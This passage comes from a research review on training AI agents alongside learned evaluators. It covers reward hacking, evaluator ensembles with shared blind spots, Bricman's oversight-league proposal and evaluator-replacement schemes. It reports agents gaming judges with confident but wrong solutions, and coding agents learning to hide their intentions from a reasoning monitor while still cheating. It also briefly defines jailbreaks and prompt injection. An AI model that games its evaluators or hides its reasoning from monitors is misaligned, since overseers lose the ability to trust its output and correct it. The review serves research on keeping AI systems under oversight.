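The result suggests that league exploiters copied from one model will tend to find the same loopholes, since they start by producing the same kinds of output. A trick that the judge always accepts may go unnoticed if none of them writes it. Giving exploiters different starting points, as Han and colleagues did in StarCraft, changes which loopholes they can reach. Lyu and colleagues tested only one small agent, on maths problems with integer answers, and used only patterns that other researchers had already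 published. Their method ranks known loopholes but cannot list unknown ones.

### Blind spots that every evaluator shares

A varied group of models can share a blind spot. The loop attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those are high rates for a player that loses to amateurs. A league of these programs could have trained for a long time without any of them exploiting the blind spot.

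*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) reports a similar result with language models. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved school maths problems. An evaluator read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?", and the agent's reward was the log-probability of "Yes". With the agent's own model as evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or kept repeating the final answer.

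Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the scores of four evaluators: the agent itself and three frozen models from different developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The agent had learned to write wrong solutions that most of the evaluators endorsed. The evaluators may all tend to agree with confident claims, and averaging doesn't remove an error they share.

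Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can help. Suppose that J evaluators make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and that the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The group is therefore worth J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent evaluators. The table gives this effective number for several values.

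| Correlation of errors | 4 evaluators | 10 evaluators | 100 evaluators | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from 4 evaluators to 100 reduces the typical error by only about 10%. Adding a fifth evaluator with different errors would reduce it more than adding dozens of similar ones.

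More optimisation can cancel the gain. If an agent writes K answers and the evaluators pick the one with the highest average score, Afrin and Shihab prove that, under assumptions about how often large errors occur, the expected overestimate of the chosen answer's quality is at most √(2v log K), plus any fixed bias on that prompt. Here v is the variance of the average error. The square-root term is the same for one evaluator choosing among 16 answers as for four independent evaluators choosing among 65,536. If the four evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, they reach that same value at about 84 answers.

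In Afrin and Shihab's tests on real reward models, four evaluators were worth about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because they measured quality with another learned judge, whose own errors look like errors shared by all the evaluators. In a separate test on maths problems, averaging five evaluators picked a correct answer 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators did. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the test had little room to show a large benefit.

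Looking for answers on which evaluators disagree finds only the errors that differ between them, so it misses the errors they all share. Suppose three evaluators all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 while each evaluator overrates it by 5. The scores are identical in both cases, and Afrin and Shihab prove that without further assumptions no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish them. A league that sends only disputed answers to human reviewers would leave both cases unchecked.

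Some outside source of truth has to settle disagreements, and Rentschler and Roberts found that a small amount helped a lot. When they gave the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. With correct answers to only 1%, it declined slightly but did not collapse. School maths makes this unusually easy because each problem has one right answer, so an evaluator that can see it only needs to compare two numbers.

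## The oversight league proposal and its assumptions

Paul Bricman proposed the *oversight league* in *Oversight Leagues: The Training Game as a Feature* (2022), the first post in *Hypothesis Subspace*, his series of proposals for making AI systems act as people intend. In an oversight league, an agent and an evaluator are trained to keep outdoing each other, and the evaluator gets extra help so that it always stays slightly ahead. Bricman took the use of past opponents from AlphaStar and the contest between two different kinds of player from generative adversarial networks (GANs). The post makes an argument and sketches a design but reports no experiment.

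### The argument

Bricman lists five assumptions and notes that the list is not complete:

1. Nobody will write down an exact definition of human values before powerful AI is in use, so developers will have to rely on an evaluator that only approximates them.
2. A capable enough agent can fool any fixed evaluator, and an agent that keeps improving faster than its evaluator will eventually fool it. An evaluator's capability here means its ability to avoid being fooled.
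3. People can't improve as evaluators at an arbitrarily high rate, so a capable enough agent will eventually fool them too.
4. An agent can still learn from an evaluator that is slightly ahead of it.
5. If the agent gets even slightly ahead, it can use the opportunity to gain a lasting advantage without the evaluator noticing.

An approximate evaluator will eventually fail if it never changes, so it has to improve at least as fast as the agent. People can't improve it that quickly, so its improvement has to be automated. Because falling behind once could be disastrous, the evaluator also needs training that the agent doesn't get. The agent can still learn from a slightly better evaluator, so keeping the evaluator ahead doesn't have to stop the agent's progress.

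If a(t) and e(t) are the capabilities of the agent and evaluator at time t, the league has to maintain

0 < e(t) − a(t) < w,

where w is the largest lead from which the agent can still learn. Bricman gives no estimate of w and no way to measure the lead during training. The margin for error may be small. If the agent had a 1-in-1,000 chance of slipping ahead at each update, independently of the others, it would do so at least once in 1,000 updates with a probability of 63%.

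His evidence that w is greater than zero is that GANs sometimes train successfully even though one network is usually ahead. He adds that ordinary supervised learning works despite a huge initial gap between the training data and an untrained model. Both comparisons are weaker than they look because the learner receives a gradient that shows how to change its output. A reinforcement learning agent usually receives only a score, and if the evaluator rejects everything it tries, every attempt gets the same score.

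Bricman would gladly abandon the league if someone defined human values exactly, or if people with AI assistance could keep up with the agent.

### Signals that each side gives the other

Most of the training comes from the contest between agent and evaluator. In what Bricman calls *present exploitation*, each side trains against the other's latest version. The agent looks for the evaluator's blind spots, and the evaluator learns to detect the agent's tricks. In *past exploitation*, each side trains against a difficult mixture of the other's earlier versions. This keeps the evaluator from forgetting old tricks and pushes the agent towards blind spots that have lasted through many updates.

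He compares these signals to AlphaStar's main exploiters and league exploiters, but the resemblance is loose. AlphaStar's exploiters were separate players, and the main players learned from them. In the oversight league, the exploiter is the agent that developers hope to deploy. Training therefore rewards that agent for behaviour the evaluator is supposed to prevent, and the league relies on the evaluator to stop the behaviour from earning reward. With a separate exploiter, developers could discard the model that had learned to cheat and keep its outputs as training data.

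### Extra training for the evaluator

*Future exploitation* trains the evaluator against versions of the agent that don't exist yet. The system simulates several more updates of the agent, then adjusts the current evaluator to do well against the result. Let φ be the evaluator's weights and θ₀ the agent's. If S is the score that the agent tries to raise and η is the step size, the simulated agent follows

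θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η ∇S(θₖ, φ),

where the gradient is taken with respect to the agent's weights. After K steps, the system changes φ to reduce the evaluator's loss L(θ_K, φ). A different evaluator would have pushed the agent somewhere else, so θ_K depends on φ as well, and the full gradient is

dL/dφ = ∂L/∂φ + (∂L/∂θ_K)(dθ_K/dφ).

Ordinary training uses the current agent in place of θ_K and leaves out the last term, which describes how the agent will respond to the change.

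In the three-shortcut game, when the agent uses shortcut A, ordinary training pushes the evaluator to look only for A. Looking ahead to the agent's best response shows that the agent would then switch to another shortcut and score 1. The same is true of any rule that looks for only one shortcut, so looking ahead leads the evaluator to the even mixture.

Bricman took this idea from unrolled GANs and sees it as a promising place to look for formal guarantees. It would be difficult to apply to language models because a gradient can't pass directly through a choice of words. Developers would instead have to estimate how the agent's training responds to the evaluator. The simulation might also produce a dangerously capable agent, so Bricman suggests running it in isolation and letting out only the update to the evaluator. He acknowledges that the simulated agent might manipulate that update, but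 thinks it unlikely to do so without setting off alarms inside the evaluator. That defence relies on today's evaluator catching a later and stronger agent, and his own assumptions give little reason to expect that it would.

The evaluator also gets training that needs no opponent. In *adversarial robustness* training, the system takes an input x with a known correct verdict y and searches for the small change δ that causes the largest error:

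max loss(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

It then trains the evaluator on the altered input. The limit ε keeps the change small enough that the original label is still correct. Some versions of this training provably bound the error within that limit. The method comes from image classification, where the changes can be too small for people to see. In text, adding "not" can reverse an answer's meaning, so developers would need another definition of a harmless change. The bound also doesn't cover outputs far from every labelled example.

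Bricman's addition, *contrastive dreaming*, allows large changes to the input. The system optimises an input until the evaluator gives it the highest possible score, then trains the evaluator to treat that input as bad. The name refers to DeepDream, a technique that can, for example, alter a picture to make a classifier detect dogs more strongly, until the picture no longer looks like any real dog.

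Dreaming could uncover blind spots that an agent would take a long time to reach. Lyu and colleagues found that an agent exploits a loophole only if it already produces the right kind of output often enough, whereas dreaming searches the evaluator's inputs directly. The inputs it finds are hard to label, however. If the evaluator is poor, its highest-scoring input is probably nonsense, but if the evaluator is good, that input may be excellent, and labelling it bad would make the evaluator worse. Checking these examples against trusted answers therefore becomes more important as the evaluator improves.

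Bricman also suggests training the evaluator to predict which stage of training an old adversarial example or dream came from, which might help it recognise its own recurring weaknesses. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings are optional in his design. Both sides could use them, but giving them only to the evaluator would help it stay ahead.

### Capability on a single scale

The requirement that the evaluator stay ahead assumes that one number can describe each side's capability. A commenter on the post gave a counterexample in which agent A can fool a very strong evaluator, E, but not a very weak one, e. Almost every other agent fools e, but e has a simple rule that rejects any agent with exactly the same source code as A.

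| | Agent A | A typical other agent, B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evaluator E | Fools E | Fails |
| Weak evaluator e | Fails | Fools e |

Suppose each agent and evaluator has a number, and an agent fools an evaluator exactly when the agent's number is higher. The table then requires A > E ≥ B > e ≥ A, which is impossible. The same problem occurs in games without a ranking.

Bricman agreed that this was probably his most fragile assumption, but wondered whether his training procedure could ever produce an evaluator like e. The post acknowledges that an evaluator might be better than the agent at some kinds of interaction but worse at others, which would make its lead hard to enforce. The commenter's evaluator is artificial, but similar reversals occur in trained systems, such as the Go attackers that defeat KataGo but lose to amateurs.

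Even if no single scale exists, there is still reason to keep updating the evaluator, because an agent can learn to fool a fixed one. But the evaluator can then be far ahead on one kind of trick and behind on another, so e(t) − a(t) has no clear meaning and an average lead would offer little protection.

### Many evaluators can fit the same examples

Another commenter asked what connects the evaluator's standard to what people want. It is easy to measure what makes someone press a "Like" button but much harder to measure their preferences. In a further comment, someone asked whether the league merely swaps the problem of aligning one system for that of aligning a two-part system.

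Bricman replied that the league splits the problem. Developers can train the agent to satisfy the evaluator because the evaluator runs on a computer. The evaluator learns human values from a fixed set of good examples supplied by people and a growing set of bad examples supplied by the agent.

The objection is that many evaluators fit the same initial examples, and nothing in the process ensures that training produces the one people want. Suppose the good examples are medical answers written by doctors. An evaluator could fit them by rewarding accurate advice, advice that sounds confident, or anything in a doctor's style. A bad example from the agent might be inaccurate but confident, which would rule out the evaluator that rewards confidence, but only if someone or something knows that the answer is inaccurate.

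A GAN avoids this need by counting everything the generator produces as fake. With equal numbers of real and generated examples, the best possible discriminator gives an input x the score

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_agent(x)),

where the two probabilities are how often x appears among the real examples and among the agent's outputs. If an oversight league used the same rule, an accurate answer that the agent writes nine times as often as doctors do would score only 0.1. The evaluator would be learning who wrote the answer, not whether it was right. An agent that reproduced the doctors' answers perfectly would score 1/2 on everything, and one that found better answers than theirs would lose points for it.

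Bricman cited GANs as evidence for his proposal. Their images come much closer to real ones than random noise does, even though nobody can define what makes an image look real. He admitted that the images still contain artefacts, and that he didn't know how GANs compare with models trained on good examples alone. That is the comparison that would show whether the contest adds anything. He also wasn't sure the agent's pressure would lead the evaluator all the way to an accurate model of human preferences. He accepted that never interacting with people is a serious shortcoming in an evaluator, and considered letting it ask them for more good examples.

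In *(Structural) Stability of Coupled Optimizers* (2022), Bricman proposed a way to test how much the choice of initial examples affects the evaluators. Developers would draw several new sets from the original examples at random, allowing repeats, and run a separate league on each. Each set would leave out about 37% of the original examples. If the resulting evaluators differed widely, people could label more of the kinds of examples that caused the differences.

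Comparing the evaluators is difficult because two that agree on every sampled input may disagree elsewhere. Bricman suggested optimising an input to make their verdicts differ as much as possible. He recognised that agreement would not prove the evaluators right, but thought it might count slightly in their favour, since human values seem fairly stable and distorted versions of them are unlikely to converge. This support is weak because all the sets come from the same original examples, so every evaluator could inherit the same mistake. Bricman also warned that a very stable process might fix today's values in place when people would want them to change.

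### Whether a brief lead is irreversible

Taken literally, the assumption that any lead for the agent is catastrophic would rule out the league itself. The evaluator learns from tricks that fooled it, so the agent must be ahead on each new trick at least briefly. The assumption is more plausible for a lead that the agent can use beyond the exercise, for example to influence its later training.

Whether developers can recover from a failure depends largely on whether they notice it. KataGo's developers could retrain it after each new attack because every loss showed in the final score. Liu and colleagues found the invented refusals in their experiments only by reading the outputs, because no score revealed them.

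Bricman considers two remedies if the assumption is too strong: extra training might help the evaluator catch up, or the evaluator might signal that developers should restore an earlier version of the agent. He notes that restoring it also depends on whether the agent would accept correction. An evaluator can't send the signal if it fails to detect its own blind spot, so developers would also need an independent check, such as cases with trusted answers or a separate evaluator used only for audits. Keeping an evaluator out of training gives the agent fewer chances to learn that evaluator's weaknesses, but it also means developers can't use the evaluator's verdicts to improve the agent.

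Bricman considers the league to have already failed if the agent can simulate the evaluator internally and work out how to fool it. His design is meant to prevent this and includes no plan for escaping it.

Keeping the evaluator ahead of the agent from the start of training is also hard. *doing oversight from the very start of training seems hard* considers proposals in which the overseer is a strengthened version of the model it oversees. Near the start of training, the model's weights are almost random and contain little to interpret, and the model is too weak to help oversee itself. Some pretraining therefore has to happen without oversight. An oversight league could train its separate evaluator in advance, but an agent built on a pretrained language model would still have learned a great deal before its first match.

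### The claim that safety costs almost nothing

The *alignment tax* is what developers give up in money, time or performance to make a system safe. Bricman considers it negligible for an oversight league because the evaluator can improve without limit, and so can the agent as long as it stays slightly behind. Improvements in the evaluator also give the agent more to learn from. He admits that the evaluator would need a lot of resources, but argues that using fewer would be unsafe.

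That last step shows that the extra work is necessary, but there may still be a lot of it. If the evaluator looks five agent updates ahead each time it learns, and the two sides take turns, the system simulates five agent updates for every one it keeps. It must also store past versions, generate adversarial examples and check some of their labels. As the repeated attacks on KataGo showed, this kind of contest can take far more work than training one side alone.

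The agent's progress would also slow down. If the agent could improve twice as fast as the evaluator, keeping it behind the evaluator would roughly double the time it needs to reach a given level. A developer competing with others might find that delay harder to accept than the extra computing costs.

### From the proposal to DebateGPT

Bricman later led a project that resembled part of the league. In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe DebateGPT, a language model that plays every party in a debate against itself. An algorithm called ArgRank scores the parties. It uses smaller models to estimate how strongly each statement supports the others, then gives high scores to statements supported by other high-scoring statements. After each batch of debates, the system updates DebateGPT, discards the debates and generates new ones.

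DebateGPT trains through self-play under a fixed evaluator, so it lacks the central feature of an oversight league, which is an evaluator that trains against the agents. It also has no archive of earlier versions. Bricman and colleagues warn that DebateGPT might forget simple techniques and become vulnerable to its earlier versions, and they suggest an AlphaStar-style league as a future remedy.

Their tests of ArgRank's components show why keeping the evaluator fixed was risky. They wrote 100 valid arguments and 100 similar-looking fallacies. For example, "if the dog detects an intruder, it barks" implies that a silent dog has detected no intruder, but not that a dog that has detected no intruder will be silent. They measured how often each model rated a random valid argument above a random fallacy. The smallest model, with 22 million parameters, did so about 70% of the time, and the largest,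 with 304 million, about 48%, which is no better than chance. When they rearranged the statements into new arguments, models of every size performed at about chance level. The models seemed to judge whether a conclusion sounded sensible, so a debater could learn to exploit them with plausible fallacies.

Bricman called the project's preliminary results poor. He said he would now replace ArgRank with established methods for analysing arguments, and fine-tune only a small set of added weights on the winning side's statements. Training only those weights would also make it practical to store past versions for a league.

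Anthropic described a related design in an autumn 2023 progress update on its debate research. Debaters trained by self-play, while a judge trained extensively against a fixed population of debaters. The judge learned from questions whose answers the experimenters knew, so the correct verdicts it trained on did not depend on the debaters.

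## Replacing the evaluator during training without losing the standard

Bricman's league needs an evaluator that improves as fast as the agent, so the evaluator has to change during training. But once it changes, scores from different times are no longer comparable. If a lenient reviewer accepts 60% of an agent's papers one week and a stricter reviewer accepts 50% the next, the agent may have become better or worse. A league that uses such scores may rank an old agent above a newer one only because a more lenient evaluator scored it.

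The standard can also drift as the agent and evaluator move away from the truth together, even if nobody updates a model's weights. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes experiments in which one model repeatedly judges another's attempts. The score can keep rising across attempts while the true quality falls.

### Retraining on the latest exploits

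The simplest way to update a reward model is to retrain it on the agent's current outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sampling these outputs every 2,000 training steps, labeling them again and adding them to the reward model's training data. When developers discover an exploit, the guide recommends restoring the last clean version of the agent, doubling the penalty on KL divergence and adding the exploit to the reward model's bad examples.

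The new labels have to be trustworthy, because a labeller with the same blind spot as the reward model would reinforce the error. The interval between refreshes also matters. Liu and colleagues' agents learned to fool their judges within 1,200 steps, so their runs would have ended before the first refresh, although the amount of training in a step can vary between systems.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that repeatedly refreshing the evaluator can reduce overoptimization, but only with certain choices about how to update the models and which data to carry over.

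A repaired reward may also suit only the agent that was training during the repairs. Each repair responds to something that agent did, so a new agent that learns along another path may find errors that nobody has repaired. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested this with a method that learns a correction from feedback and adds it to a flawed reward function. New agents trained from scratch on the repaired function performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But when training in the glucose simulation continued for many more steps than the repair process had used, performance got worse. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair.

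Developers could run a similar test on any evaluator that has trained alongside an agent. They would freeze the evaluator, train a fresh agent against it for longer than before, and compare the agent's scores with trusted answers.

Another option is to leave the reward model unchanged, so that its scores keep their meaning, and train a detector for its exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a "hacker" to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model and an "auditor" to recognise the hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. A hacker trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, though it wasn't rewarded for that, which is a reason to keep exploiters separate from any agent that developers plan to deploy.

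If the auditor's verdict affects the agent's reward, the agent can learn to fool the auditor too. Wang and colleagues warn that mutual adaptation may end in an "obfuscated equilibrium", in which reward hacking continues but the evaluator no longer detects it. They describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor that read coding agents' written reasoning caught more reward hacking than one that saw only their actions. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training signal, agents learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions and went on cheating. A falling alarm rate therefore can't show whether agents have stopped cheating or learned to hide it.

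### A search that improves agents and evaluators together

Developers therefore need a check that neither the agent nor the current evaluator can influence. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) builds one into a system whose agents and evaluators improve together. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Recent practical versions test each change instead. "Red Queen" refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

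The system changes code, not the weights of the underlying language models. It keeps an archive of *workspaces*, each containing an agent that does the task, an evaluator, and a *meta-agent* that can edit the workspace's prompts, tools and programs, including its own. At each step, the system either creates an edited copy of a workspace or tests an existing one on one more task. It is more likely to copy and edit workspaces whose descendants have done well. Under the usual settings, the archive holds about 63 workspaces after 1,000 tests.

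An evaluator here improves by getting better instructions and procedures. For example, the first reviewer of software patches made a single call to a language model. The strongest later one applied each patch to a scratch copy of the code before judging it.

The system divides the search into *epochs*. In each epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents, so their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search produces challenger evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with trusted answers. The anchor is a set of real papers with their accept or reject decisions for paper reviewers, and a set of International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) proofs with human marks for proof graders. At the end of the epoch, a challenger can replace the frozen evaluator only if it does better on the anchor.

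The meta-agent has no access to the results used to decide promotions. It works from a separate set of training cases, and a third set, unused during the search, is used for the final test.

### Choosing the next evaluator

Iacob and colleagues compare evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy. If an evaluator has judged S anchor cases correctly and F incorrectly, its score is

BB = the ε-quantile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F).

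The beta distribution describes how plausible each accuracy is after these results, if all accuracies were equally plausible beforehand. With ε = 0.05, as in the experiments, the evaluator's true accuracy is above BB with 95% probability. An evaluator needs at least five results to qualify.

Suppose an incumbent faces two challengers.

| Evaluator | Correct anchor cases | Accuracy | Lower bound |
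|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0.616 |
| Challenger A | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.607 |
| Challenger B | 18 of 20 | 90% | 0.729 |

Challenger A made no errors in five cases, so the probability that its accuracy is below b is b⁶. Setting b⁶ = 0.05 gives a bound of b = 0.607. Five cases are too few for A to beat the incumbent, even without errors. Challenger B has the highest bound and becomes the frozen evaluator for the next epoch. If two bounds tie, the incumbent stays.

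The rule prevents promotions based on short records, but it still allows promotions based on small differences in score. A challenger with 17 correct answers out of 20 would have a bound of 0.671 and also replace the incumbent, although one extra correct answer is very little evidence of a better evaluator. Having many challengers makes lucky promotions more likely. An evaluator with a true accuracy of 80% has a 21% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 cases right. With ten such challengers and independent results, the chance that at least one scores that high is 90%.

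Iacob and colleagues prove that if every candidate's estimated score is within η of its true score on the anchor, one replacement can lower the evaluator's true score by at most 2η. With errors of up to 5 percentage points, a replacement could lower it by up to 10 points. If every candidate judges the complete validation set and the system compares their exact scores, each replacement must raise the score on that set. Repeated selection could still favour evaluators that happen to suit those cases, and only the held-out test would reveal this.

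### Erasing the old evaluator's scores

Promoting a better evaluator has little effect if the old one's scores still decide which agents the search prefers. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 60 of a writer's 100 papers, and its stricter replacement has accepted 2 of 10 from the same writer. Only the stricter reviewer has judged a newer writer, accepting 4 of 10 papers. If the system pools all the scores, it ranks the older writer higher, with 56% of papers accepted against the newer writer's 40%, even though the stricter reviewer accepted only 20% of the older writer's papers.

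The system records which evaluators each score depended on. When a new evaluator replaces an old one, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one and recalculates the rankings. Results that did not depend on the old evaluator, such as those from software tests, remain valid. The system also keeps the papers and patches, so the new evaluator can judge them when the search returns to a workspace.

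When Iacob and colleagues switched erasure off, the rankings from before and after the evaluator was replaced correlated at 0.90 or higher. With erasure on, the correlation settled well below 1 in all three domains they examined, but the best line of workspaces survived. Replacing the evaluator therefore changed the direction of the search without restarting it.

It is less clear whether erasure also produces better evaluators. In a smaller experiment on paper reviewing, reviewers reached 95.0% accuracy on the anchor with erasure and 92.9% without it, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. The benefit of replacing the reviewer at all was clearer, because a reviewer that stayed fixed for the whole run ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers and could no longer help the search improve the writer.

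### Spacing the replacements

Each replacement can force the system to score all earlier work again. If it could replace the evaluator after every test, a run of B tests might require 1 + 2 + … + B = B(B + 1)/2 re-scorings. The main runs had a budget of 12,288 tests, which would mean about 75 million re-scorings.

The system therefore allows replacements only at checkpoints, and each checkpoint comes ρ times as far into the run as the one before. The last checkpoint comes no later than test B, so it requires at most B re-scorings, the one before it at most B/ρ, and so on. The total is at most

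B + B/ρ + B/ρ² + … = ρB/(ρ − 1).

With ρ = 2, as in the experiments, checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., 8,192 tests. The re-scorings add up to at most 16,383, below the general limit of 2B, or 24,576. More frequent replacements require more re-scorings, and with ρ = 1.25 the limit rises to 5B.

The drawback is that evaluators stay frozen for longer as the run goes on. An agent that finds a blind spot just after test 4,096 can exploit it for another 4,096 tests before the system can replace the evaluator. In a post about an earlier version, the researchers present the longer epochs as an advantage because later, better evaluators get more time to guide the search. That is true as long as the agents don't find a way to fool those evaluators.

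### Results against a fixed evaluator

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with HGM-H, a similar search that never replaces its evaluators. The table shows how the best agent from each search performed on held-out tasks.

| Task | Judged by | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 software tasks | Software tests | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, 166 programming tasks | Software tests | 69.9% | 71.7% |
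| Paper writing, 100 papers | Four AI reviewers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted |
| Proof writing, 20 IMO problems | Three AI graders | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 |

In the two coding domains, software tests already provide a trusted score, and the learned reviewer adds a second opinion. On DeepSWE, using GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the new coder solved 23 of 28 tasks and the other solved 21. Each coder came from a single search, and with so few tasks, the standard error of each pass rate is 7 to 8 percentage points. The new coder also led by two tasks at medium effort and one at high. The Polyglot difference is three tasks out of 166, though the new search needed 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens.

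The reviewer's verdicts probably explain little of the DeepSWE result. Every reviewer before the last one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests, and the last one took over after the winning coder already existed. Even the last reviewer was a poor judge, accepting 21% of the failing patches it saw but only 35% of the passing ones. Iacob and colleagues suggest that attempts to improve the reviewer may have improved the coder as well, because 83% of the accepted code edits changed parts of the workspace that affect both.

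The largest gain is in paper writing, and most of it doesn't depend on a longer search. The best writer used about five times the baseline's tokens, but another writer from the same run reached 38.8% with nearly the same number of tokens as the baseline. One of the four reviewers on the panel came from the new system and might have favoured that system's writers, but the gain remains without that reviewer, with the best writer at 43.7% and the baseline at 25.7%.

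The panel's verdicts still don't show whether the papers are good. Acceptance rates for the same writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86% across the panel's four members. All four ran on GPT-5.5, which also wrote the papers, so they may share blind spots that averaging can't remove. No human reviewed the generated papers.

The proof results are mixed. After 37.9 million tokens, the new system's prover had the same score as the baseline's prover after 21.5 million. The prover in the table appeared only after 88 million tokens. A hand-built prover, based on a method that had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, scored 4.07 and earned full marks more often (55.0% against 48.3%).

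The grader that evolved alongside the best prover gave full marks to 60% of that prover's proofs, while the other two graders gave full marks to 40% and 45%. All three gave full marks to 55% of the hand-built prover's proofs. We would expect this pattern if the best prover and its grader had drifted together. But the evolved grader was also the most accurate of those tested on proofs with human marks, so it may have recognised valid proofs that the others missed. Without human marks for the new proofs, we can't distinguish between the two explanations. When Iacob and colleagues left this grader out, the best prover scored 4.03, against 4.08 for the hand-built prover and 3.60 for the baseline.

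Another experiment used repeated runs and no AI judge. Agents wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot while the system added larger and larger obstacles to a walking course, changing the task rather than the evaluator. The final test was whether the reward functions could teach the robot to jump, which it never did during the search. All five searches with changing tasks produced a jumping robot, compared with three of five with a fixed task. This supports changing the standard in controlled stages, though the experiment didn't test a learned evaluator.

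### Turning accepted papers into test cases

The baseline's reviewer agreed with 88% of the real decisions in the held-out test, more than any other reviewer tested. Yet it accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The anchor contained no AI-written papers, so a reviewer could score well on it and still be far too lenient with the agent.

Iacob and colleagues used the displaced reviewer's own decisions to correct this. After a replacement, the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted became an *adversarial pool*, and the next reviewers earned credit for rejecting them. The selection score became

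Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4,

where p₊ is the share of good anchor papers that the reviewer accepts, p₋ the share of bad anchor papers it rejects, and r the share of the pool it rejects. In practice, the system uses a lower bound for each of the three.

Suppose one reviewer accepts 76% of the good papers, rejects 92% of the bad ones and rejects nothing in the pool, for a score of 0.61. A harsher reviewer accepts 62% of the good papers, rejects 98% of the bad ones and rejects 70% of the pool. It scores 0.73 and wins, although its average accuracy on the anchor is 4 points lower. A reviewer that rejected everything would score 0.50, because half the score depends on accepting good papers.

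The reviewer selected this way accepted 32% of the 100 human-written test papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the new system's writers. It judged 80% of the human-written papers correctly, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced. Half of the human-written papers were good, which implies that it accepted about 31 of the 50 good papers and only one of the 50 bad ones. The earlier reviewer had accepted about 38 good papers and four bad ones.

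The pool works like a league's archive, since later evaluators have to handle outputs that fooled earlier ones. But no trusted judge had confirmed that the old reviewer was wrong about these papers. The method treats every accepted AI-written paper as a mistake, so a reviewer may learn to recognise authorship instead of quality, as a GAN's discriminator does. Accepting AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates is fair only if their quality is similar, which nobody measured.

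In an experiment on proof grading, the complete method agreed with human marks on 67.3% of proofs, compared with 58.8% without the pool. In a control where the prover's and grader's code could evolve but the evaluator guiding the search stayed fixed, agreement was 65.7%. Each figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the experiment can't show that replacing the evaluator caused the improvement.

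### The limits of the anchor

The mathematical guarantees apply only within an epoch and only if the evaluator stays the same. If a company updates the language model behind a frozen reviewer, the reviewer's standard can change even though its code does not. The runs may also have been too short to reveal slower drift. In a July 2026 post about the earlier version, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues called the results early and said they had not yet tested longer runs at scale.

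The anchor's answers can be wrong too. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions on papers and human marks for proofs are imperfect, and that a weak or biased anchor would let evaluators drift. Learning the prejudices of the people who made those decisions would make a reviewer look more accurate.

Even a perfect anchor prevents drift only on the kinds of cases it contains, and it doesn't train evaluators to make distinctions that those cases don't test. Iacob and colleagues want to add further objectives and use the anchor as a guardrail instead of the main target. Their first attempt, the adversarial pool, changed how reviewers treated AI-written papers. The anchor would need to include AI-written papers with trusted judgements to test whether the new verdicts on such papers are more accurate.

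## Attackers and defenders trained together in language models

In most competitive training of language models, the two sides are trained while the grader that judges them stays fixed. The setting is usually *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. A *jailbreak* is an attack that gets a model to produce content its developer prohibits. A *prompt injection* hides instructions in a model's input, such as a web page it reads, to override what its developer or user wants.

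Red-teaming becomes a game when an attacker model writes the input, a defender model responds, and a grader decides which model won. The defender is rewarded both for resisting the attack and for doing its task, because a model that refused everything would be safe but wouldn't be useful. In league training terms, the defender is the agent, the attacker is an exploiter, and the grader is the evaluator.

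If the grader is fixed, training the attacker and defender against each other doesn't correct any blind spots the grader has. If the grader doesn't recognise harmful advice written as a poem, for example, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting such poems. Training then steers it towards other attacks, and the defender never learns to withhold the poems. If the grader instead counts some harmless answers as failures, the attacker gets rewarded for provoking them, and the defender learns to avoid them.

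### One model in both roles

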